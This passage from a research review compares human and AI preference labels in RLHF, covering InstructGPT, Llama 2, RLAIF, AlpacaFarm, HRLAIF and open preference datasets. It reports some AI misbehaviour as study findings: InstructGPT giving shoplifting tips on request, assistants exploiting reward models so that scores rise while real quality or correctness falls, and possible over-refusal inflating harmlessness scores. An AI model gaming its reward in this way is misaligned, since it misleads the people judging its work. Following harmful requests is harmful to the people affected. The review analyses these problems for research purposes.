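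"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also varied the KL penalty to test different strengths of optimization against an early version of the reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The benefit of a fixed set of labels therefore depends on how strongly training optimizes against the reward model built from them.

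### InstructGPT's data and labelers

InstructGPT applied the same three steps to requests of every kind, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020. Ouyang and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each step:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Demonstrations |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
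| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing further |

The customers typed their prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page where they could try an earlier InstructGPT trained only with SFT. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the second row represents about 200,000 to 1.2 million preference pairs before the team dropped ties.

OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and for how well they answered delicate prompts. Nineteen of them later filled in a survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the evaluations used a somewhat different standard from the training.

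The team trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against one 6-billion-parameter reward model. They also made two versions of each RLHF model. One used ordinary PPO. The other, PPO-ptx, mixed in text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

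The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second part, where *z* is a passage of pretraining text, is higher when the model still predicts that text well. A larger γ gives the second part more weight, and PPO is the case where γ is zero. "InstructGPT" normally refers to PPO-ptx.

### What InstructGPT's labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in its prompt did better, SFT did better still, and PPO did best. Adding the pretraining text made little difference to the labelers' preferences.

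In head-to-head tests at the largest model size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73.4% of the time, give or take 2 points. This is the most direct evidence of what training on human comparisons added. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Oddly, InstructGPT did no better against prompted GPT-3 than against the stronger SFT model, but the margins of error overlap.

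In a more famous result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows how much post-training can do, but it is weak evidence of how much preference labels contribute. GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor RLHF, so the comparison reflects the combined effect of both steps.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, without the screening test, who supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who did, so the reward model had not simply learned the tastes of a few dozen people.

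### Truthfulness, toxicity and benchmark scores

The results of automatic tests are more mixed. Those below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. Higher scores are better except for toxicity, and the prompts for the last four tests included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
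| Toxicity when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity when asked to be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that require reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

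Comparisons probably improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, but by much less than the first row of the table suggests. RLHF appears to more than double the SFT model's score there, but other models graded those answers. According to the paper's acknowledgments, two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that the automatic grades overstated PPO's gains. Human graders found only small improvements over GPT-3, and the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the model to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, PPO's score fell to 38.2%, compared with 25.7% for SFT.

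Labelers also found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text. As in the size comparison, the GPT-3 baseline had no SFT.

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT scored lower on toxicity than GPT-3, but SFT alone had already achieved nearly all of the reduction. When asked to be offensive, both RLHF models scored far higher than the SFT model. Human raters also found the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that some of these were very short or garbled.

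This makes sense because the labelers were told to put helpfulness first. The resulting model followed instructions more faithfully, including harmful ones. When asked how to shoplift without getting caught, it offered tips. Preference training made the assistant better at what the labels favored, which did not include refusing. By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2 both used comparisons made specifically about harm.

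On the last three tests in the table, PPO scored well below SFT. The team called such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into PPO training recovered most of these losses and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. In a test on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the normal size.

Labelers liked PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, so the extra pretraining text used in PPO-ptx can't be the reason they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model.

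### Why Meta moved from demonstrations to comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) write in *Llama 2* that many of them at first preferred supervised data to reinforcement learning, which they regarded as unstable and somewhat obscure. They set aside millions of public demonstrations and improved the model by using a few thousand good ones from their own vendors instead. They stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations.

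Meta stopped collecting written answers partly because of an informal check. The team compared annotators' answers with samples from the SFT model on 180 examples and was surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. A model that already writes about as well as its annotators can learn little from more of their answers, so Meta moved the annotators toward comparing responses instead.

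This is a plausible reason for comparisons to help where demonstrations have stopped helping. Touvron and colleagues add that annotators vary in skill, and SFT trains the model to imitate their careless answers along with their good ones. Annotators are more consistent when they compare answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the careless ones low scores. Across successive versions of the assistant, the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. But the scores came from a reward model of the kind used in training, so some of that improvement was bound to appear.

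Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, about 51 for every demonstration. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, picked the better one, and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. They also trained the reward models on public preference data, which included 33,139 synthetic comparisons.

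The helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 63.2% of held-out pairs, but many of those pairs were nearly tied. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the annotator had rated one answer significantly better and 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Accuracy was still rising with more training data when all the available data had been used.

### Weekly batches and five versions

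Meta collected the comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. As the assistant improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had learned to score, so before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions. Lambert loosely calls such data on-policy because it comes from a recent model closely related to the one being trained. He thinks it matters a great deal, but says that the public documentation is thin and consists partly of reports like Meta's, which describe many rounds of training without testing the effect of fewer.

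The team trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and used only **rejection sampling** until version 4. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. If a model writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the reward model gives it the highest score, fine-tuning makes excellent answers more common, and the next round starts from a better model.

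Rejection sampling trains the model the same way as SFT, and the human labels affect only which answers it imitates. Much of what Meta reported as RLHF was therefore training the model to imitate its own best answers. Meta added PPO only for the later versions, on top of rejection sampling.

Version 3 of Llama 2-Chat was trained only on samples from version 2, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team solved this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

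Among the Llama 2 assistants, only the 70-billion-parameter model sampled and selected its own answers. The smaller ones learned from the answers it selected, so their gains came from both human preferences and a stronger teacher, a mixture that also complicated Sharma and colleagues' experiments. The largest model therefore gives better evidence of what the human comparisons contributed.

### How good Llama 2 became

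Touvron and colleagues compared successive SFT and RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, using 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety. When scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat's win rate passed 50% on both measures after RLHF version 3. Because Llama 2-Chat had been trained to raise those scores, the team also used GPT-4 as a judge. The win rate was lower with GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

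Human raters were less favorable to the 70-billion-parameter assistant. In a separate evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, they preferred it to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters agreed least when two assistants were closely matched, as these were.

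Llama 2 was clearly competitive with the ChatGPT of early 2023, but its win rate against ChatGPT doesn't measure how much RLHF improved on SFT. InstructGPT's 73.4% is the better measure of that gain. Llama 2 is stronger evidence about how to run RLHF and why a team might choose it than about how much it helps.

### What else changed between SFT and RLHF

InstructGPT's SFT and RLHF models differed in more than the use of comparisons, and so did Llama 2's:

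| Difference | InstructGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts; customers wrote all of the PPO prompts and all of the main test | Annotators wrote new prompts for the comparisons throughout the project |
| Human data | About 13,000 demonstrations, then rankings for 33,000 prompts | 27,540 demonstrations, then 1.4 million comparisons |
| Computation | 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT, 60 for PPO-ptx | Two passes over the demonstrations, then five versions of RLHF |
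| Answers in training | People's answers for SFT, the model's own for PPO | People's answers for SFT, the model's own afterward |
| Evaluators | The contractors who labeled the training data, plus a second group | Meta's reward models, plus GPT-4 and human raters |

The most serious problem is the difference in training prompts. Labelers compared InstructGPT's SFT model with the reinforcement learning model on customer prompts, but the SFT model had been trained on only 1,430 such prompts and the reinforcement learning model on 31,144. The SFT demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labelers wrote and 88 for customer prompts. An SFT model trained mostly on short answers to tasks that labelers invented was not the strongest possible baseline.

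Another result in the paper suggests how much this could matter. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and did the same with a similar collection called T0. These models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against the usual SFT model. Changing the prompts and demonstrations, without any preference labels, therefore moved the win rate by at least 20 points, compared with 23 points for RLHF. Public language tasks are further from customers' requests than the labelers' invented prompts were, so the mismatch between those prompts and customers' requests probably explains less than 20 points of RLHF's gain, though it could still explain a fair share.

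Computation is a weaker explanation for PPO-ptx's advantage over SFT. PPO-ptx used about 12 times as much computation, but the team had already searched for the best number of SFT passes over the demonstrations and settled on 16. More computation on the same demonstrations was therefore unlikely to help, and new demonstrations would have needed more human work.

The team chose the SFT model with the highest reward model score as the baseline, which favored SFT because human comparisons had already helped to pick it. InstructGPT started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The 73.4% is therefore more impressive than the same result against InstructGPT's own starting model would be.

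RLHF works partly because the model trains on its own answers, as the rejection sampling example shows. This doesn't require human labels, since a reward model trained on AI labels could have chosen among the same answers.

### The share that belongs to human labels

There is strong evidence that adding comparisons and optimizing against them produced assistants people preferred to the SFT models these teams had. This held for both summaries and general requests, and labelers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT. Some of the gain surely came from the content of the labels, since PPO needs a reward to determine which answers to favor, and in the summarization test a reward learned from people beat ROUGE under the same selection procedure.

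It is harder to say how much of the gain would have remained with better-matched demonstrations, because none of the three projects spent the same human effort, on the same prompts, writing answers instead of comparing them. The 73.4% is therefore the gain from a whole second stage of data collection and training, and the part due to the comparisons themselves is probably smaller.

None of these experiments involved training an assistant on AI labels. The closest was a test of the labels themselves, in which Touvron and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers from Meta's held-out data and asked it to choose the better one. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, compared with 63.2% and 64.5% for the corresponding Meta reward models. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 got more than half of the way from chance to the reward models' accuracy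 without training on any of Meta's comparisons. It was also given only a one-line question, without the guidelines that Meta gave its annotators. It beat both of the public reward models in the same test, one of which did worse than guessing on safety. Meta's reward models had the advantage of learning from the same annotators whose choices they were predicting. The test doesn't show whether an assistant trained on GPT-4's choices would have been any worse.

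## Replacing human labels with AI labels in otherwise matched experiments

Testing whether AI labels produce a worse assistant than human labels do requires a matched experiment, in which the answer pairs stay fixed and only the labeler changes. Few published experiments meet that standard. The two best known appeared in 2023, and their results differ somewhat.

### PaLM 2 in place of human labelers

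Lee and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment. They trained Google's small PaLM 2 XS model as the assistant and used the much larger PaLM 2 L to label the pairs. The human labels came from two existing datasets, OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, the team first asked PaLM 2 L to discuss the two answers. They then added that discussion to the prompt, asked which answer was better, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They averaged each answer's probability over both orders, so an answer that got 80% when listed first and 60% when listed second would get a label of 70%. Using both orders matters because PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times on 18% of summary pairs, nearly always the first.

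Human evaluators then compared the finished assistants. The figures in brackets estimate what the results would have been with answers of equal length.

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over SFT | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over SFT | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless rate (SFT alone: 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

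On the first two tasks, the assistants trained on AI labels and on human labels showed no statistically significant difference. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-labeled assistant's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. These ties are informative because both assistants clearly beat SFT on these tasks. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither clearly beat SFT after the length correction.

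A small difference could still have gone unnoticed. The evaluators rated about 2,000 sets of answers across the study, and even if all of them had gone into a single comparison, sampling error would have been about 2 points either way.

The exception was harmlessness, where AI labels had a statistically significant 12-point advantage. But the human and AI labelers had different instructions. Anthropic's crowd workers picked the safer answer, while PaLM 2 L also saw two worked examples, one about embezzlement and one about ransomware, in which the answer with usable advice was the harmful one. These clear examples may have set a stricter standard. Over-refusal could also account for some of the gain, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure it.

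Two details of the method could have affected the ties. For summaries, the AI-label reward model started from the SFT model and the human-label one from plain PaLM 2 XS, because each was more accurate that way. This probably mattered little, since swapping the starting points changed accuracy by about a point or less. The selection of final models is a larger concern, because an AI judge influenced both arms and may have made the two assistants more alike. The team picked four high-scoring versions from each training run, then chose among them using a language model's estimate of their win rates and a manual check of a dozen examples.

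### Smaller labelers and direct scores

PaLM 2 L was a much stronger model than the assistant, so its labels could have helped mainly by transferring some of its ability, as GPT-4's did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues tested this by having an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS label the summaries. It labeled poorly, agreeing with the human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. When the two summaries in a pair were swapped, it chose the same position both times in 56% of cases.

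Evaluators nevertheless preferred the resulting assistant to the SFT model 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the large labeler. After the length correction, both figures were 59%. Averaging the labels over both answer orders probably helped a great deal. If a labeler favors whichever answer comes second, the two results roughly cancel, and the pair gets a label near 50%, which has little effect on the reward model. Strong labels then come mostly from pairs where the labeler responded to the content.

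The team also tried training without the pairs or the reward model. During reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 XS rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, if the model gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average would be 7.5. The team then rescaled this average to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward. On summaries, this direct method beat SFT in 74% of comparisons. It also beat the assistant trained on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the length correction.

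One plausible explanation is that a labeler scoring each new answer directly doesn't go out of date as the assistant changes, which is the problem Meta's weekly batches were meant to solve. But direct scoring also avoids the errors a reward model makes when it learns the labels imperfectly, and that could explain the result too.

On helpful dialogue, the direct method won 66% of comparisons with SFT. The scorer and the starting assistant were the same model, so the gain can't have come from a stronger teacher. The model could apparently recognize better answers than it usually wrote.

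Combining human and AI labels didn't help. Training with a reward model built from both kinds produced summaries that beat SFT summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test. The difference was not significant, and the team tried only one way of combining the labels. They suggested training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved assistant's answers, but did not test this.

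### A small advantage for people in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether training methods developed cheaply with AI labels could then be used with human labels. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. Both crowd workers and OpenAI models labeled these pairs. The team then trained assistants with PPO and had people compare their answers with DaVinci003's on 805 instructions.

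| Training | Win rate over DaVinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT alone | 44% |
| PPO with deliberately noisy AI labels | 43% |

GPT-4's labels improved on SFT by 6 points, compared with 11 for human labels. The 5-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not certain.

The design also favored the human labels, because the same pool of crowd workers labeled the training pairs and judged the finished assistants, as in InstructGPT's main test. Lee and colleagues' study used labels from datasets that other companies had collected earlier, so its human labels presumably didn't have this advantage. This may partly explain why only one of the studies found a gap.

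The crowd workers' labels were not entirely independent of GPT-4, because Dubois and colleagues dropped one worker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time and deleted that person's labels. They also tuned PPO separately for the two kinds of label, using a KL penalty ten times as strong for human labels as for simulated ones. Separate tuning is reasonable if each kind of label works best with its own settings, but it means the experiments differed in more than their labels.

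The noisy labels in the last row came from 13 AI labelers, built by varying the prompts and using GPT-4, ChatGPT and DaVinci003. The team then flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate a pattern they had seen with human labels, where PPO improved the assistant for a while and then made it worse. They saw no such decline with consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. The noisy labels reproduced the decline, but the assistant trained on them was no better than SFT.

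AlpacaFarm is better known for finding that the models' order by win rate was almost the same with AI labels and AI judges as with human labels and human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judges differed. A researcher could therefore use AI labels to find out that PPO beats a rival method, even though human labels would give a somewhat better assistant.

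### Why low agreement doesn't make the AI worse

Many papers treat human labels as the right answer and judge an AI labeler by how often it agrees with them, although people often disagree with each other. In Dubois and colleagues' data, a single crowd worker agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. The pool of AI labelers, without the added noise, agreed with such a vote 65% of the time.

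Suppose that for every pair there is a majority view, the verdict most people would reach. One person's label matches it 75% of the time, the AI's label matches it 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two labels agree when both match the majority view or both miss it:

$$0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.6375 + 0.0375 = 0.675$$

The AI agrees with the person only 67.5% of the time, although it is more accurate than the person. Two people with the same 75% accuracy would agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. Even an AI that always matched the majority view would agree with a single person's labels only 75% of the time.

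AI and human agreement rates are comparable only if they are measured on equally difficult pairs. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, and compared this with an estimate of 73% to 77% for agreement among people. But they measured the AI's rate after removing pairs on which human labelers were unsure, while the human estimate covered the whole dataset. The AI was therefore tested on easier pairs, so the figures don't show that it was as reliable as a person.

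A reward model's agreement with human choices can be just as misleading. On all three of Lee and colleagues' tasks, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than the one trained on AI labels, by 5.1 points for summaries, 8.2 for helpfulness and 2.4 for harmlessness. Yet the assistants trained with these reward models tied on the first two tasks, and the AI-label assistant did better on the third. The team also labeled the summary pairs with a basic prompt and with a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The reward model from the basic prompt predicted human choices better, 77.9% to 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt assistant 59% of the time. With only one run of each, this is weak evidence about prompts, but it is a good reason to train the assistant before deciding which labels are better.

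Random mistakes matter less as labels accumulate. If three people label each pair in the example and the majority wins, accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, about as good as one AI label. With five people, it reaches 90%. A reward model benefits similarly from single labels on many similar pairs, because random mistakes favor each kind of answer about equally often. It still needs more pairs to learn the same thing from noisy labels, and AlpacaFarm shows that noise can do a lot of harm with only 10,000 pairs.

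### Mistakes that more data doesn't remove

The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, but a labeler can also be wrong about the same kind of answer every time. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs contain a short, correct answer and an elaborate, wrong one. The AI always picks the elaborate answer in those pairs and is right on the other 850, so its accuracy is still 85%. People make mistakes at random on a quarter of all pairs, so they are right on about 750, including about 112 of those 150 pairs.

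In the human labels, the short, correct answer wins about three times out of four, so a reward model trained on them with the Bradley–Terry formula learns to score that answer about 1.1 points higher. In the AI labels, the correct answer loses every time. Labeling 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 would only reinforce the wrong rule that a reward model learns from them, and having the same AI label each pair three times would change nothing.

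Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant toward answers the reward model overrates, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains, so an error on 15% of the pairs can become a much more common fault. In the example, the assistant would learn to write elaborate answers whether or not they were correct.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Dubois and colleagues estimated noise by how often one label differed from the majority of other labels from the same source, which was about 35% for people and 10% for GPT-4. They estimated bias by how often the majority of four AI labels differed from the majority of four human labels, which was 33% for one of their best GPT-4 prompts. Some of that 33% must be human noise, since the majority of four people who disagree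 this often isn't very reliable.

These measurements help explain the AlpacaFarm result, in which human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's but produced the better assistant, at least as judged by the same crowd workers. "Low bias" here means only that human labels are right on average about what people prefer, not that people prefer correct answers.

### Preferred more often, but less often correct

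*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a biased AI labeler can affect an assistant. The researchers used ChatGPT to rank answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO. On 240 new prompts, human evaluators chose which of two answers they preferred and judged whether each answer was satisfactory on its own, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

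After training on ChatGPT's labels, the assistant won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, and then to 54.6% with further training. The wins came mostly from adding detail or improving the layout of answers that were already good enough. The added detail also introduced mistakes. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the SFT model gave only that line, while the new assistant quoted a long passage and added an inaccurate account of the poem.

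Errors in ChatGPT's labels explain much of this. Li and colleagues had people check samples of the labels and found that 78% were right for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have done as well. ChatGPT tended to favor detailed, attractive answers even when they were wrong, much like the AI labeler in the example above.

To fix this, the team checked correctness separately. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT compared each final answer with a reference answer, and all correct answers ranked above all wrong ones. ChatGPT then ranked only the correct answers by their reasoning. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The new assistant won 56.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, and 65.0% of its answers were satisfactory.

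On 240 test prompts, the assistant trained with ordinary AI labels gave 11 fewer satisfactory answers than the SFT model, and the one trained with checked labels gave 5 more. These changes are small. The benchmark results are more convincing. The SFT model averaged 47.3 over four tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. When the two assistants were compared at the same point in training, the one with ordinary AI labels averaged 39.4 and the one with checked labels averaged 47.3. The assistant with checked labels had also trained on 1,000 extra harmful prompts, but a version without them did about as well at its best.

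"HRLAIF" had no arm trained on human labels, so it can't show that people would have done better. ChatGPT is also a weak labeler by current standards. A 2026 model would get far more of those multiple-choice questions right, and verifiable rewards now often replace preference labels in mathematics. The paper's finding that win rate and correctness can move in opposite directions still matters. Lee and colleagues measured win rates on summaries and helpful dialogue, so their ties don't rule out a difference in correctness. They did notice that the human-label assistant sometimes invented details and the AI-label one sometimes wrote clumsy sentences, but blind ratings of 70 examples showed no significant difference.

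### Matched comparisons since 2025

Researchers have recently focused mostly on how to divide the labeling between people and models. Lambert reports that sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to an AI seems to give the best results on broader tests, though he knows of no study focused on the right balance across many kinds of task.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find the difficult pairs. A language model labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels, then looks for pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. If the chosen answer scores 2 points below the rejected one, for example, the Bradley–Terry model gives that label only a 12% chance, so it is probably a mistake. People label pairs from this group, the team automatically flips the labels in the most extreme cases, and the process repeats.

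On HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summary data, this procedure matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Assistants trained with DPO on the mixed labels beat those trained on all the human labels, possibly because the procedure removed some random mistakes in the human labels.

The method is much better at finding scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If the AI labeler always picks the more elaborate answer, the reward model will learn to score elaborate answers higher, and those labels will look trustworthy. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the pairs on which the reward model and the labels agree most strongly. Checking this sample, which is less than 0.1% of the data, should reveal a badly misaligned labeler but could easily miss a bias that affects one kind of question.

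How people label also matters. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then used the labels in the process that built Skywork-Reward-V2. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the early reward model slightly. Adding notes on the task and what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which let annotators consult search engines and language models, raised it to 3.2. Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so only the last gain is clearly larger than the differences between the sets. Experiments that use quick crowd-worker labels may therefore underestimate what careful human labeling can add, although some of the benefit in this study came from AI help.

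*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is the newest direct comparison. It replaced 50,000 original labels in HH-RLHF with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. It also tested random labels, which few studies do. Human evaluators preferred DPO with the original labels to DPO with the probe's labels, and both did better than random labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the probe's labels did better than the originals. But the evaluators saw only 250 pairs of answers, spread over three training setups and two baselines. If these were divided evenly, each comparison had about 42 pairs and a sampling error of about plus or minus 15 points, which is too large to tell whether the reversal was real.

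## Human and synthetic preference datasets compared in open training recipes

Because matched experiments are rare, much of the evidence on human and AI labels comes from teams that trained the same model separately on different preference datasets. The datasets usually differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the labeler. But they cover many more skills than the matched studies did, and the developers of open recipes relied on them when choosing synthetic data.

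### How UltraFeedback turns scores into pairs

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, is the synthetic dataset that researchers most often use as a point of comparison. Its prompts come from existing collections, including FLAN's language tasks and ShareGPT's conversations. Four models answered each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored each answer on separate aspects, such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

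Developers usually convert the scores into pairs by averaging each answer's scores. They label the answer with the highest average as chosen and pick one of the lower-scoring answers at random as rejected. If the four answers average 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.5, the first is chosen and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one.

This rule tends to produce clearer pairs than a human labeler gets. If answer quality followed a bell curve, the best of four answers and a random one of the other three would differ by 1.37 standard deviations on average, while two answers picked at random would differ by 1.13. Some of UltraFeedback's strength could therefore come from how it pairs answers, regardless of who scores them.

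### Fourteen sets of pairs, one model

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Llama 2, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 sets of preference pairs. Two sets were versions of UltraFeedback, one using GPT-4's single overall score for each answer and the other using the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects of the answer. The table gives the main results. It shows three of the six categories, and its last column averages all six.

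| Preference data | Labels from | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
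| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback improved on SFT by 4.2 points, while HH-RLHF, the best human-labeled dataset, improved on it by 1.3. About 85% of UltraFeedback's gain came from truthfulness and instruction following. None of the 14 datasets changed the factuality score, which measures academic knowledge, by as much as a point.

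The two largest gains, in truthfulness and instruction following, are open to doubt. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA with automatic grading, which had overstated the gains of InstructGPT's PPO models. Two of the three instruction-following tests are versions of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback. In a separate test, Ivison and colleagues found that optimizing harder against a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels kept raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate while mathematics scores fell. Some of UltraFeedback's lead therefore probably just reflects closer agreement with GPT-4.

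Dataset size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF. When the team cut HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback's size, the model trained on it averaged 57.8, still 3.2 points behind the one trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback also led under PPO. HelpSteer, a human-labeled dataset from Nvidia, did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs.

HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both use aspect scores, which Ivison and colleagues credit for some of the datasets' strength. Only the two UltraFeedback rows isolate this effect, since they share prompts, answers and labeler. The row with aspect scores was 0.7 points higher, a small difference for single training runs.

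The two AlpacaFarm rows are the closest to a direct comparison of human and GPT-4 labels. GPT-4's labels did better by 0.7 points, but there were twice as many of them. Neither set moved the average by more than 0.6 points from SFT, so this is weak evidence about which labels are better. In the original AlpacaFarm study, where people judged the finished assistants, human labels did better by 5 points.

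### What Chatbot Arena's voters taught

In the table, training on Chatbot Arena's volunteer votes from 2023 cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the 2024 release cut it to 58.1.

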